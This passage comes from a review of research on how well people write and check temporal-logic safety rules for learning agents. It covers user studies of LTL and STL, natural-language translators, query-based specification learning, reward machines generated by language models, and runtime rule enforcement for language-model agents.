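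| A chain of "nexts" covers all the steps in between | G ¬XXX red, meant as "never red three times in a row" | Red comes on once, at step 5, which the formula forbids |

The first belief was especially common. About half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 students in 2022 showed it when they explained formulas. Two of the formal methods researchers, as well as students, showed the third.

The third formula in the table is too weak, so a shield built from it would allow violations. The fourth is far too strict, because it forbids red altogether from step 3 onwards. As with mistakes in a shield's model, a designer will probably notice the strict rule sooner than the weak one.

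Ordinary English causes part of the confusion. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the statement that a robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full with the statement that its motor is on until it reaches its destination. The first doesn't say when the robot has to leave, while the second suggests that the motor stops on arrival. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has only one "until", which doesn't require the robot to leave or the motor to stop.

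The choice of keywords matters too. The 2021 students used a tool whose keyword for the "next" operator was "after". Some put it between two conditions, as they would in English, and the tool accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning from the one intended. The following class used the keyword "next_state", which Greenman and colleagues think was an improvement. They also persuaded the developers of Alloy, the modelling language behind the tool, to change how it treats spaces, so that putting "after" between two conditions now produces an error message.

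### How much training helps

Training seems to help, but not enough to make formulas reliable. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected more than 3,000 answers from five further surveys for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. In two of them, students on an embedded systems course answered questions after reading about LTL in a textbook, then a harder set after a lecture. They got 66% of their formulas wrong the first time and 63% the second.

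At a symposium on temporal logic in artificial intelligence, respondents made mistakes in 34% of the formulas they wrote. Many were leading researchers, but they were short of time and had to handle both ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL) and a version for runs that end. Students on a specialised course did better on similar questions, with error rates of 21% one year and 25% the next. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the groups received different selections of questions.

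The students on the specialised course in 2023 also took the earlier LTL survey as homework, and 92% of their answers were correct, compared with about three quarters in the 2021 class. Some people can evidently learn to use LTL well. However, the 2023 group were final-year and master's students who had chosen a course on this kind of logic, so the result is weak evidence of how a plant operator would do after a short course.

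Most reinforcement learning episodes end, so the version of LTL for finite runs matters. In this version, X green is false if there is no next step. If red comes on in the last step of an episode, the run therefore breaks the rule G (red → X green), even though the light had no chance to turn green. A second operator, "weak next", allows this case, but the writer has to know that both operators exist. Errors about how many steps a formula requires were among the most common in these surveys.

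### Judging whether a rule keeps a robot safe

People who never write formulas may still have to approve them, for example when a program translates plain language into a formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people do this. Their 62 participants came from the general public and from formal methods research groups, and 13 were familiar with formal methods.

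The participants saw a grid on which a blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home without being caught by stationary red agents. They also saw an STL specification of how the blue agent would move. They had to decide whether every path that satisfies the specification wins the game, some lose, or no path satisfies it. Each participant judged 30 cases, with the specification presented as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

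On average, 45% of participants' answers were correct. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would have given about 33%. However, half of the specifications were valid, so a person who approved every one would have been right about half the time, slightly more often than the average participant.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but when a specification allowed the blue agent to lose, they were wrong more often than right. These errors are dangerous because they lead people to approve specifications that permit failure. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning path.

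The participants preferred the rules translated into English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were only part of the problem. The hard part was probably considering every path that a rule allows, which is just as hard in English.

Participants familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate, but the link was weak. These 13 participants were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a specification is safe. Siu and colleagues point out that these experts may rarely check specifications by hand, and that auditors or lawyers, whose job includes looking for loopholes, might do better.

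Papers on formal methods have often assumed that people can understand such rules. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can understand temporal logic, and none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

### Examples, feedback and tutoring

If people approve a rule after finding one winning path, making them explore more might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, using a similar game with 55 participants. Two of the three main groups had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that satisfied it before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked each path against the specification and rejected those that broke it. A control group only gave an answer.

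| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

There were two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and the scores can't be compared directly with the 45% in the earlier experiment. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with fewer than 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Drawing paths took almost twice as long.

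The task may have encouraged the error it was supposed to prevent, because a person can draw three winning paths for a rule that also allows a losing one. When the specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than correct ones to come with paths that satisfied it. One participant took a more useful approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing paths that a rule allows, or having a program find them automatically.

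Feedback seemed to make the work less frustrating. Only one person in the group with feedback complained of confusion or frustration, while more than half of all such complaints came from the group that drew paths without feedback. Participants in that group were not told when a path broke the specification, and 34% of their paths did.

The *LTL Tutor*, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025), creates multiple-choice questions by changing a correct formula to reflect common mistakes found in Greenman's surveys. For "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later", the correct formula is G (engine → F headlight). One wrong option omits G and another omits F, so each corresponds to a particular misunderstanding. After a wrong answer, the tutor shows a run on which the chosen and correct formulas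 differ. After five wrong answers, it also explains the learner's most likely misconception, and it asks more questions about the operators the learner has trouble with.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. Problems with "always" were again the most common, making up 29% of the errors. The learners chose answers from a list, so these results don't show that they could write a correct formula on their own. The paper doesn't measure how much people learn from the tutor. The 2026 talk by Prasad and colleagues addresses this by relating the chance of a correct answer to the number of questions a learner has already answered, but this can't show whether the tutor works better than ordinary exercises.

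The talk also presents a method in which the person judges example runs instead of reading formulas. The program takes two of several candidate formulas and finds a run that satisfies one but not the other. The person then decides whether this run is acceptable. For "the red light is on exactly once", the program could show a run in which red comes on at steps 0 and 2. A person who rejects it rules out the faulty formula F (red ∧ X G ¬red).

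Prasad and colleagues tested this with people who knew almost nothing about LTL, using candidate formulas that participants in the earlier surveys had written. With three to nine candidates, people typically made 8 to 13 judgements. The procedure relies on the skill that people were best at in *Little Tricky Logic*, and it doesn't require them to imagine the dangerous run themselves. It can find the right formula only if that formula is among the candidates, but a person who rejects all of them learns that the right one is missing.

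### If-then rules and rewards as alternatives

The error rates for LTL don't show that people would do better with another notation. Without LTL, a designer would often use if-then rules or a numerical reward, which also have problems.

If-then rules are familiar from home automation apps, where a person might set a lamp to come on when the front door opens. The app checks the rule repeatedly, so the writer doesn't have to remember to include "always". But the writer still has to distinguish between an event and a lasting condition. Suppose the laundry robot's rule is "if the gate opens, stop". If someone switches the robot on while the gate is already open, the rule doesn't apply, because the robot was off when the gate opened. "If the gate is open, stop" covers this case.

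The same ambiguity came up in *Little Tricky Logic*. When a sentence contained "Blue will turn on", some students described a change from off to on, but Greenman and colleagues had meant only that the light would be on now or later. The researchers accepted the students' reading as reasonable. The ambiguity is in the English sentence, so it would affect any notation.

A numerical reward requires a different kind of knowledge. Suppose the laundry robot loses 1 point per step, and the designer adds a penalty of 5 points for each move while the gate is open. If the gate is open and the robot has three moves left, it loses 15 extra points by moving now, or 1 point for each step it waits. Ignoring discounting, the best policy is to wait if the gate will close within 15 steps, and otherwise to go. Raising the penalty to 10 raises the limit to 30 steps.

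The designer wanted the robot to stop whenever the gate is open, but the penalty they set determines how long waiting is worthwhile. To choose it well, they need to know how long the gate usually stays open and how many moves the robot has left. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the rule is G (gate open → halted), where G means "always", and there are no numbers to choose.

The designer can test a formula on a written trace before training starts, but usually has to train an agent to find out whether a penalty is right. Even if the agent behaves well after several rounds of adjustment, the same penalty may not work in a building where the gate stays open longer. However, a domain expert can watch an agent without knowing formal logic, and may recognise bad behaviour more easily than a bad formula.

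It is unclear whether logic is harder for people than the rewards or if-then rules it replaces, because the studies by Greenman, Siu, Hurley and their colleagues had no group that wrote those for the same task. Such a comparison would require judging the resulting agents, since a reward can't be marked right or wrong the way a formula can.

### Is there a trade-off between expressiveness and usability?

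Designers of restricted languages often rely on the plausible idea that people find a more expressive language harder to use. A proper test would vary the language while keeping the task and the participants the same. Greenman and colleagues mention two earlier experiments that compared temporal languages, but note that neither focused on why learners struggle with LTL. Their own surveys, like those of Siu and Hurley, each used one family of logic.

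The studies contain some indirect evidence, and it is mixed. Greenman's participants often misunderstood "until", and the simpler languages would avoid those errors because they don't have it. But the participants' most common mistake, leaving out "always", occurs in rules that an if-then language can state, so it comes from LTL's notation rather than its greater expressive power.

Siu and colleagues also found no significant effect of a specification's length or nesting depth on accuracy, and neither did Hurley and colleagues. But all of the specifications were fairly short, and people did so badly overall that other difficulties may have hidden an effect of complexity.

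People may also misjudge what a language can express. In the first round of *Little Tricky Logic*, participants wrongly answered four times that a sentence could not be written in LTL. In the later surveys, participants made the opposite mistake six times, giving an LTL formula for "green is on in the final state" although runs in ordinary LTL have no final state. The first mistake may lead a designer to give up on a useful rule, while the second produces a rule with a different meaning from the one intended.

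An interface can remove some errors without giving up much expressive power. A form that reads "Whenever ___, then ___ at the next step" can add "always" automatically, and the designer can still write the rule about red and green lights. SPECTRL's "ensuring" works similarly. Greenman and colleagues cite several collections of such templates, including one based on hundreds of descriptions of robot missions. Designers can still choose the wrong template or fill in the wrong conditions.

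## Giving rules through plain language, examples and feedback

A person could state the rule in ordinary words instead of filling in a template, and a program would write the formula. The person could also judge example runs or give the agent feedback while it learns. All three methods require less knowledge of logic than a template does, but the program has to infer what the person meant and can get it wrong.

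### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose someone tells the laundry robot to stay out of the kitchen until the floor is mopped. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, divide the work of turning such a sentence into an LTL formula into four stages:

1. *Lifting* finds the phrases that will become propositions and replaces them with placeholders. The sentence becomes "not p₁ until p₂", where p₁ stands for being in the kitchen and p₂ for the floor being mopped.
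2. *Translation* chooses the logical form, here ¬p₁ U p₂.
3. *Grounding* ties each placeholder to a condition the robot can check. For p₁ this might be the robot's position on its map, and for p₂ a signal from the mopping machine.
4. *Verification* tests the finished formula on example runs, some of which should satisfy it and some of which should not.

Grounding only selects from conditions that already exist. Someone still has to write the labelling function.

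*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows how lifting can fail. In one example, "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there," the translator has to recognise that "it" is the asset and "there" is the avenue. In another, a general-purpose language model dropped the word "eventually" while making a sentence sound more natural, which changes the formula. The paper's program labels each word with a number instead of rewriting the sentence, so it can't lose any words. In the second stage, the program lets the model choose only symbols that the grammar of the logic permits at that point, at most 20 instead of about 32,000.

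Every formula it produces is therefore grammatical, but it can still have the wrong meaning. For example, ¬p₂ U p₁ is as grammatical as ¬p₁ U p₂, but it requires the floor to stay unmopped until the robot enters the kitchen. On three older benchmarks, the method raised accuracy by about 5% on average, and by 14% on sentences from domains outside its training data.

### Accuracy at each stage

English and colleagues tested the stages separately in three simulated settings. The table gives the best result among the programs they compared:

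| Stage | Warehouse | Traffic lights | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting (overlap with the correct phrases) | 93% | 97% | 94% |
| Translation, given correct placeholders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding (all propositions in a sentence correct) | 13% | 51% | 69% |
| All stages together | 46% | 60% | 54% |

The logical form was the easiest part for the programs, although people find it hard to write. The perfect scores are partly due to the test, because its sentences all follow 43 patterns that a specially trained model can learn. A general language model with suitable instructions still got 88 to 92% right.

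Grounding was the weakest stage, especially in the warehouse, where 80 kinds of object go by unusual names. The translator has to map "long chair" to a bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" to a wine glass. The language models in this test were small or old by the standards of 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

The warehouse figure in the last row seems too high, since a formula with wrong propositions can't be correct. The row's figures are nearly identical to those from a separate test, in which a formula passed if it accepted one good run and rejected one bad run. Suppose the robot must always be delivering, waiting or searching, and the translator gets "searching" wrong. If the good run contains only deliveries and the bad run contains none of the three activities, the faulty formula still accepts the good run and rejects the bad one. The true share of correct warehouse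 formulas is therefore probably closer to 13% than to 46%.

Accuracy is much higher when the translator receives a list of propositions with their descriptions. In *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), language models receive such a list and write four candidate formulas for each sentence. A program finds runs that satisfy some candidates but not others, and a language model judges whether the original sentence allows each run. The models then revise their formulas, and the process repeats until enough candidates are stable and similar. On a set of robot instructions, 96% of the final formulas were equivalent to the reference formula, compared with 93% for the same language models without the comparison step.

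These percentages exclude ambiguous instructions. One instruction was "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. It is unclear whether the robot may pass through AP2 before it reaches AP1. Saha and colleagues removed 60 such sentences from two benchmarks, almost a third of the total, and clarified a few others. With the ambiguous sentences included, their system scored 88% on the robot instructions instead of 96%. Some apparent translation errors are therefore disagreements about what a sentence means, which a better translator can't resolve without asking.

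Real rules are also longer than benchmark sentences. Saha and colleagues applied their system to 108 sections of Virginia's driving law. These sections average 273 words, compared with 9 for the robot instructions. The first four candidates all had the same meaning for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the legal sections. A language model also had to write the list of 352 propositions.

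There were no reference formulas for the law, so for each formula, a program produced one short run that violated it, and the researchers judged whether the run also broke the law. The run did in 89 of 106 cases, or 84%. This test can catch a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that permits something illegal. For example, a formula that prohibits only one kind of illegal overtaking would pass.

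Rules with numbers add another source of error. "Within half an hour, climb above 10,000 feet and reach at least 200 knots" becomes

$$F_{[0,1800]}\big((\text{altitude}>3048)\land(\text{speed}\ge 102.89)\big)$$

in signal temporal logic, if the signals use seconds, metres and metres per second. A formula that keeps the number 10,000 would send the aircraft more than three times too high. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, train a small language model to call a calculator for such conversions instead of doing them itself. About 73% of the 28,880 examples in their benchmark need at least one calculation. They report better results than earlier translators.

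The benchmark also includes phrases such as "rises above", which can refer to either an event or a lasting condition.

### Translators that can decline

Most translators return a formula for every sentence, however doubtful it is. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, add a program that can withhold the formula. It calculates a doubt score from two checks:

- One language model translates the formula back into English, and another rates how well the result agrees with the original sentence. An agreement of 0.9 gives a doubt of 0.1.
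- The translator translates the sentence five times. If the largest group of equivalent formulas has three members, the doubt is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

The average of the two is 0.25, and the user receives the formula only if this is below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the program needs example sentences with reference formulas. With 600 examples and a risk limit of 10%, it chooses the highest cut-off that satisfies

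$$\frac{\text{wrong formulas accepted}+1}{600+1}\le 0.1$$

so it can accept up to 59 wrong formulas.

The limit applies to the share of all sentences that lead to an accepted wrong formula, not to the share of accepted formulas that are wrong. In the experiments with signal temporal logic, the language model GPT-5.2 got 42 to 55% of its translations wrong, depending on difficulty. With the 10% limit, the program accepted 34.7% of sentences, or about 208 in 600. If 59 of these are wrong, 28% of the formulas that users receive are wrong.

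The program can accept more translations when the translator makes fewer mistakes. For a language with spatial relations, Wang and colleagues used a specially trained model with an error rate of about 15%, and the program accepted 89% of its formulas under the same limit. For LTL, GPT-5.2 made errors in 50 to 65% of translations. Even the formulas with the lowest doubt scores included too many mistakes, so the program declined every sentence.

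The guarantee holds on average over many sets of examples and new sentences, so a particular user may see more errors. It also assumes that the user's sentences resemble the examples. When Wang and colleagues set the cut-off using sentences of one difficulty and applied it to sentences of another, wrong formulas got through in up to 15% of cases, despite the 10% limit. Adding a filter that declines unfamiliar sentences reduced the error rate in five of six such combinations, but not in the worst one.

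Someone also has to write the 600 reference formulas, and "wrong" means only that a formula differs from its reference. The benchmark for signal temporal logic and LTL has conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions, so no translator could match every reference.

Agreement between translations is only moderate evidence that they are right. Even when all five translations into signal temporal logic were equivalent, 37.5% of the formulas were wrong.

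### Why the user still has to confirm the formula

Translation saves the person from writing the formula, but they still have to check that it means what they intended. Siu and colleagues found that people often approve faulty specifications, even when they read them in English.

Translating a formula back into English can also hide a mistake. Let k mean "the robot is in the kitchen" and m "the floor is mopped". The kitchen rule has at least two plausible formulas:

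- ¬k U m: the robot stays out until the floor is mopped, and someone must mop it at some point.
- (¬k U m) ∨ G ¬k: the robot stays out until the floor is mopped, or stays out forever if nobody mops it.

A translator could reasonably turn either of them back into "stay out of the kitchen until the floor is mopped". This exactly matches the original sentence, so the user sees no reason to object and the first check in *SCP-NL2TL* does not flag a problem.

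The difference matters for a learning agent because, if the owner forgets to mop, the robot fails every episode under the first formula, however carefully it behaves. The translation studies evaluate formulas, not the behaviour of agents that use them. None of them had a layperson use a translator to give a learning agent a rule, or counted the accidents of an agent trained this way.

### Questions about example runs

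A question about an example run, as in the method of Prasad and colleagues, can settle which reading the person meant:

| Run | Someone must mop | Mopping is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Someone mops the floor, then the robot enters | allowed | allowed |
| The robot enters, then someone mops the floor | forbidden | forbidden |
| Nobody mops the floor and the robot never enters | forbidden | allowed |

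Only the last run separates them, so this is the one to show.

The sentence leaves other things open too:

| Open question | Run to show |
|---|---|
| Does someone have to mop the floor? | Nobody mops the floor and the robot never enters |
| May the robot enter at the very step when the mopping ends? | The robot enters at that step, and the floor stays clean |
| Does the rule apply again when the floor gets dirty? | Someone mops the floor, it gets dirty again, and then the robot enters |

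Three questions with two possible answers each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidate meanings. With well-chosen runs, the person's first yes-or-no answer leaves four meanings, the second two, and the third one. Fewer than three answers cannot guarantee a single meaning, because two answers have only four possible combinations and at least two of the eight meanings would share a combination. A run that separates one meaning from all the others may rule out only that one, so with poorly chosen runs the person may have to judge as many as seven.

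Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate this process for finite runs. Their program generates the candidate formulas itself instead of taking them from earlier participants:

1. The person labels a few runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with these labels, and adopts one of the shortest as its working guess.
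3. It picks a rival formula and searches for a run on which the rival and the guess disagree. If there is none, the two have the same meaning, and it drops the rival without asking.
4. The person labels the run, and the program deletes every formula that disagrees with the answer. If this includes the guess, the rival takes its place.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until no remaining formula differs in meaning from the guess. It then moves on to longer formulas, up to a preset maximum size.

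In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. The program found the correct formula after 16 labels, including the two it started with. In tests on 36 formulas, it always found the right meaning if it compared its guess with every rival. When any sequence of events was possible, this took an average of 16.2 labels, ten of them for randomly chosen starting runs. It took an average of 12.5 labels when the program showed only runs that could happen in a particular simulated environment.

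Considering only possible runs avoids questions about differences that never matter. In the Taxi environment, for example, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" describe the same runs, because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. But if someone later moves the rule to an environment where the difference matters, the formula the program chose may be wrong.

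Stopping early and testing the result on random runs can leave errors undetected. Roy and Huang tried a version that compares the guess with only three alternatives at a time. In the simulated environments, it stopped at the wrong formula up to about half the time, depending on how it ranked the alternatives. Sixty random test runs exposed only 3 of these 135 wrong formulas. The rest disagreed with the right formula on at most 0.2% of random runs. That may be acceptable for a delivery preference, but safety rules are often meant for rare runs.

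The person can also give hints by answering the program's questions, such as whether something required is missing or events happen in the wrong order. If the answer is yes, the person then specifies which events are involved. In the delivery example, the hint that a delivery must follow every pickup reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

The effect of a wrong hint depends on how the program uses it. When the program used hints to exclude formulas, correct hints reduced the average number of labels by up to 16%, but with wrong hints it found the right formula in only 54 to 74% of runs. When it used hints about the type of problem only to decide which formulas to compare first, wrong hints did no lasting harm, but correct hints saved almost no labels.

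A wrong label is more serious, because the program deletes every formula that disagrees with it, including the right one. If a person mislabels 2% of runs and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 labels is about 28%. The students in *Little Tricky Logic* misjudged more than 2% of runs, although they had to apply a given formula, which may be harder than saying what they want. A practical version would probably need to repeat some questions or let the person take back an answer.

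Roy and Huang replaced the person with a program that never made a mistake. They also assumed that the size of the correct formula was known to within one symbol. The number of candidate formulas grows quickly with size, and for a maximum size of nine, a run generated 31 million formulas and took over a minute. They did not train an agent with the results, so the method's effect on safety is unknown.

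### Reward machines written by language models

A language model can also write the whole task as a reward machine, so that the agent gets rewards for intermediate steps as well as the final one. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o uses a description and a picture of the environment to write the machine, the code for the labelling function, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the draft and the first revises it. A person can approve the result or ask for corrections, but this is optional.

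The agent receives the current instruction as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar instructions have similar lists, so learning to pick up a blue key helps the agent pick up a red one. After training on some tasks, an agent solved a new task made up of familiar steps without further training.

The generated machines helped agents considerably when rewards were rare. In three grid-world tasks with keys, doors and obstacles, an agent with a generated machine earned almost the maximum reward, while agents without one made no progress. In a game similar to Minecraft, the agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. It learned the whole sequence with the machine, but made little progress when it was rewarded only for the diamond. Creus Castanver and colleagues averaged each result over only three training runs, but the differences are large enough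 to show much better data efficiency. The experiments measured reward and success, but not accidents.

The generated code checks propositions such as "the door is open" directly in the simulator, which a robot with only a camera cannot do. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model as the labelling function, to mark when each proposition is true in recorded images.

Such labels are sometimes wrong, so the program doesn't simply trust them. Suppose the camera correctly reports "has coffee" 90% of the time when the robot has a cup, and wrongly reports it 10% of the time when it doesn't. If there was a 5% chance that the robot had just picked up a cup, a positive report raises this to

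$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}\approx 0.32$$

The agent then assigns a 32% probability to the machine being in the state "has coffee". If picking up the coffee earns 1 point, the agent receives 0.32 points at first and the rest only if later images confirm that it has the cup.

The table compares this method with the best of three others that don't use reward machines. Two of them ask a vision-language model to judge the task as a whole, and the third imitates the recorded behaviour. The last column shows how the new method performs when all the labels are correct:

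| Task | RM-VLM | Best other method | RM-VLM with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three coloured objects in order, avoiding triangles | 95% | 15% | 95% |
| Pick up three balls in order in a 3D room, never a box | 56% | 18% | 58% |
| Put a cube in a drawer with a robot arm | 87% | 6% | 86% |
| Close a drawer and a window, then lock both | 53% | 10% | 97% |

Labelling errors explain most of the failures in the last task, where the vision-language model had trouble recognising a closed drawer or window, but almost none of the failures with the balls and boxes.

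The first two tasks include a safety rule, but success rates don't show how often the agents broke it. The agents learned from a fixed set of recorded runs, so they caused no accidents during training, though accidents may have happened while the runs were being recorded.

*RM-VLM* involves more human work than its description suggests. Parac and Ardon trained the agents in the table with machines and propositions that experts had written, and they needed some correctly labelled recordings to estimate how often the vision-language model was wrong. The language model wrote machines only in a separate test, where 114 of 120 attempts were equivalent to the expert's and the other six were malformed.

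They compared it with an earlier method, Ground-Compose-Reinforce, which needs hand-designed propositions and learns its labelling function from human-labelled examples. On the grid tasks, agents that learned by trial and error did as well with labels from the vision-language model as with perfect labels. This suggests that a program can do the labelling when the images are simple, which removes much of the human work in Ground-Compose-Reinforce.

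No layperson wrote the task descriptions in these experiments and then checked the resulting machines. An instruction like "always avoid triangles" is also less ambiguous than most household instructions.

### Teaching a task in parts

People can also teach a logically structured task without describing it in writing. *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback* (2020) describes a method in which a person trains a robot on simple tasks and then combines these into more complex ones. The person tells the robot how well it is doing, and some of this feedback may be wrong.

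For the coffee task, a trainer might first teach the robot to reach the coffee machine, then to reach the office, and finally to do both in that order. Like a language model that writes a reward machine, the trainer divides the task into steps, but the trainer can also see whether the robot has mastered one step before moving on to the next.

Non-experts trained a robot in this study, and more than half of them succeeded on every mission. They also tended to divide the tasks in ways that should work well according to the theory. These results are better evidence of usability than any of the translation benchmarks, although a substantial minority of participants failed at least one mission.

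The result measures whether the robot learned the task, not how many harmful mistakes it made while learning. Feedback also comes after the robot has acted, so the trainer would still need a veto or a shield to prevent accidents.

### Rules for language-model agents

The same kinds of rules apply to language models that act through software. A shop's customer-service agent, for example, may have to confirm a customer's identity before it issues a refund. Agent-C, a system published in December 2025, enforces such rules about the order of actions while the agent works, much as a shield does. In a retail test, rules generated by a language model matched hand-written ones. This suggests that shops could save some of the work of writing rules, but it is only one test in one domain, and a new user wouldn't have hand-written rules to compare against. The agent was already trained, so the test didn't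 measure data efficiency. It also didn't show whether a shop manager could spot a missing rule.
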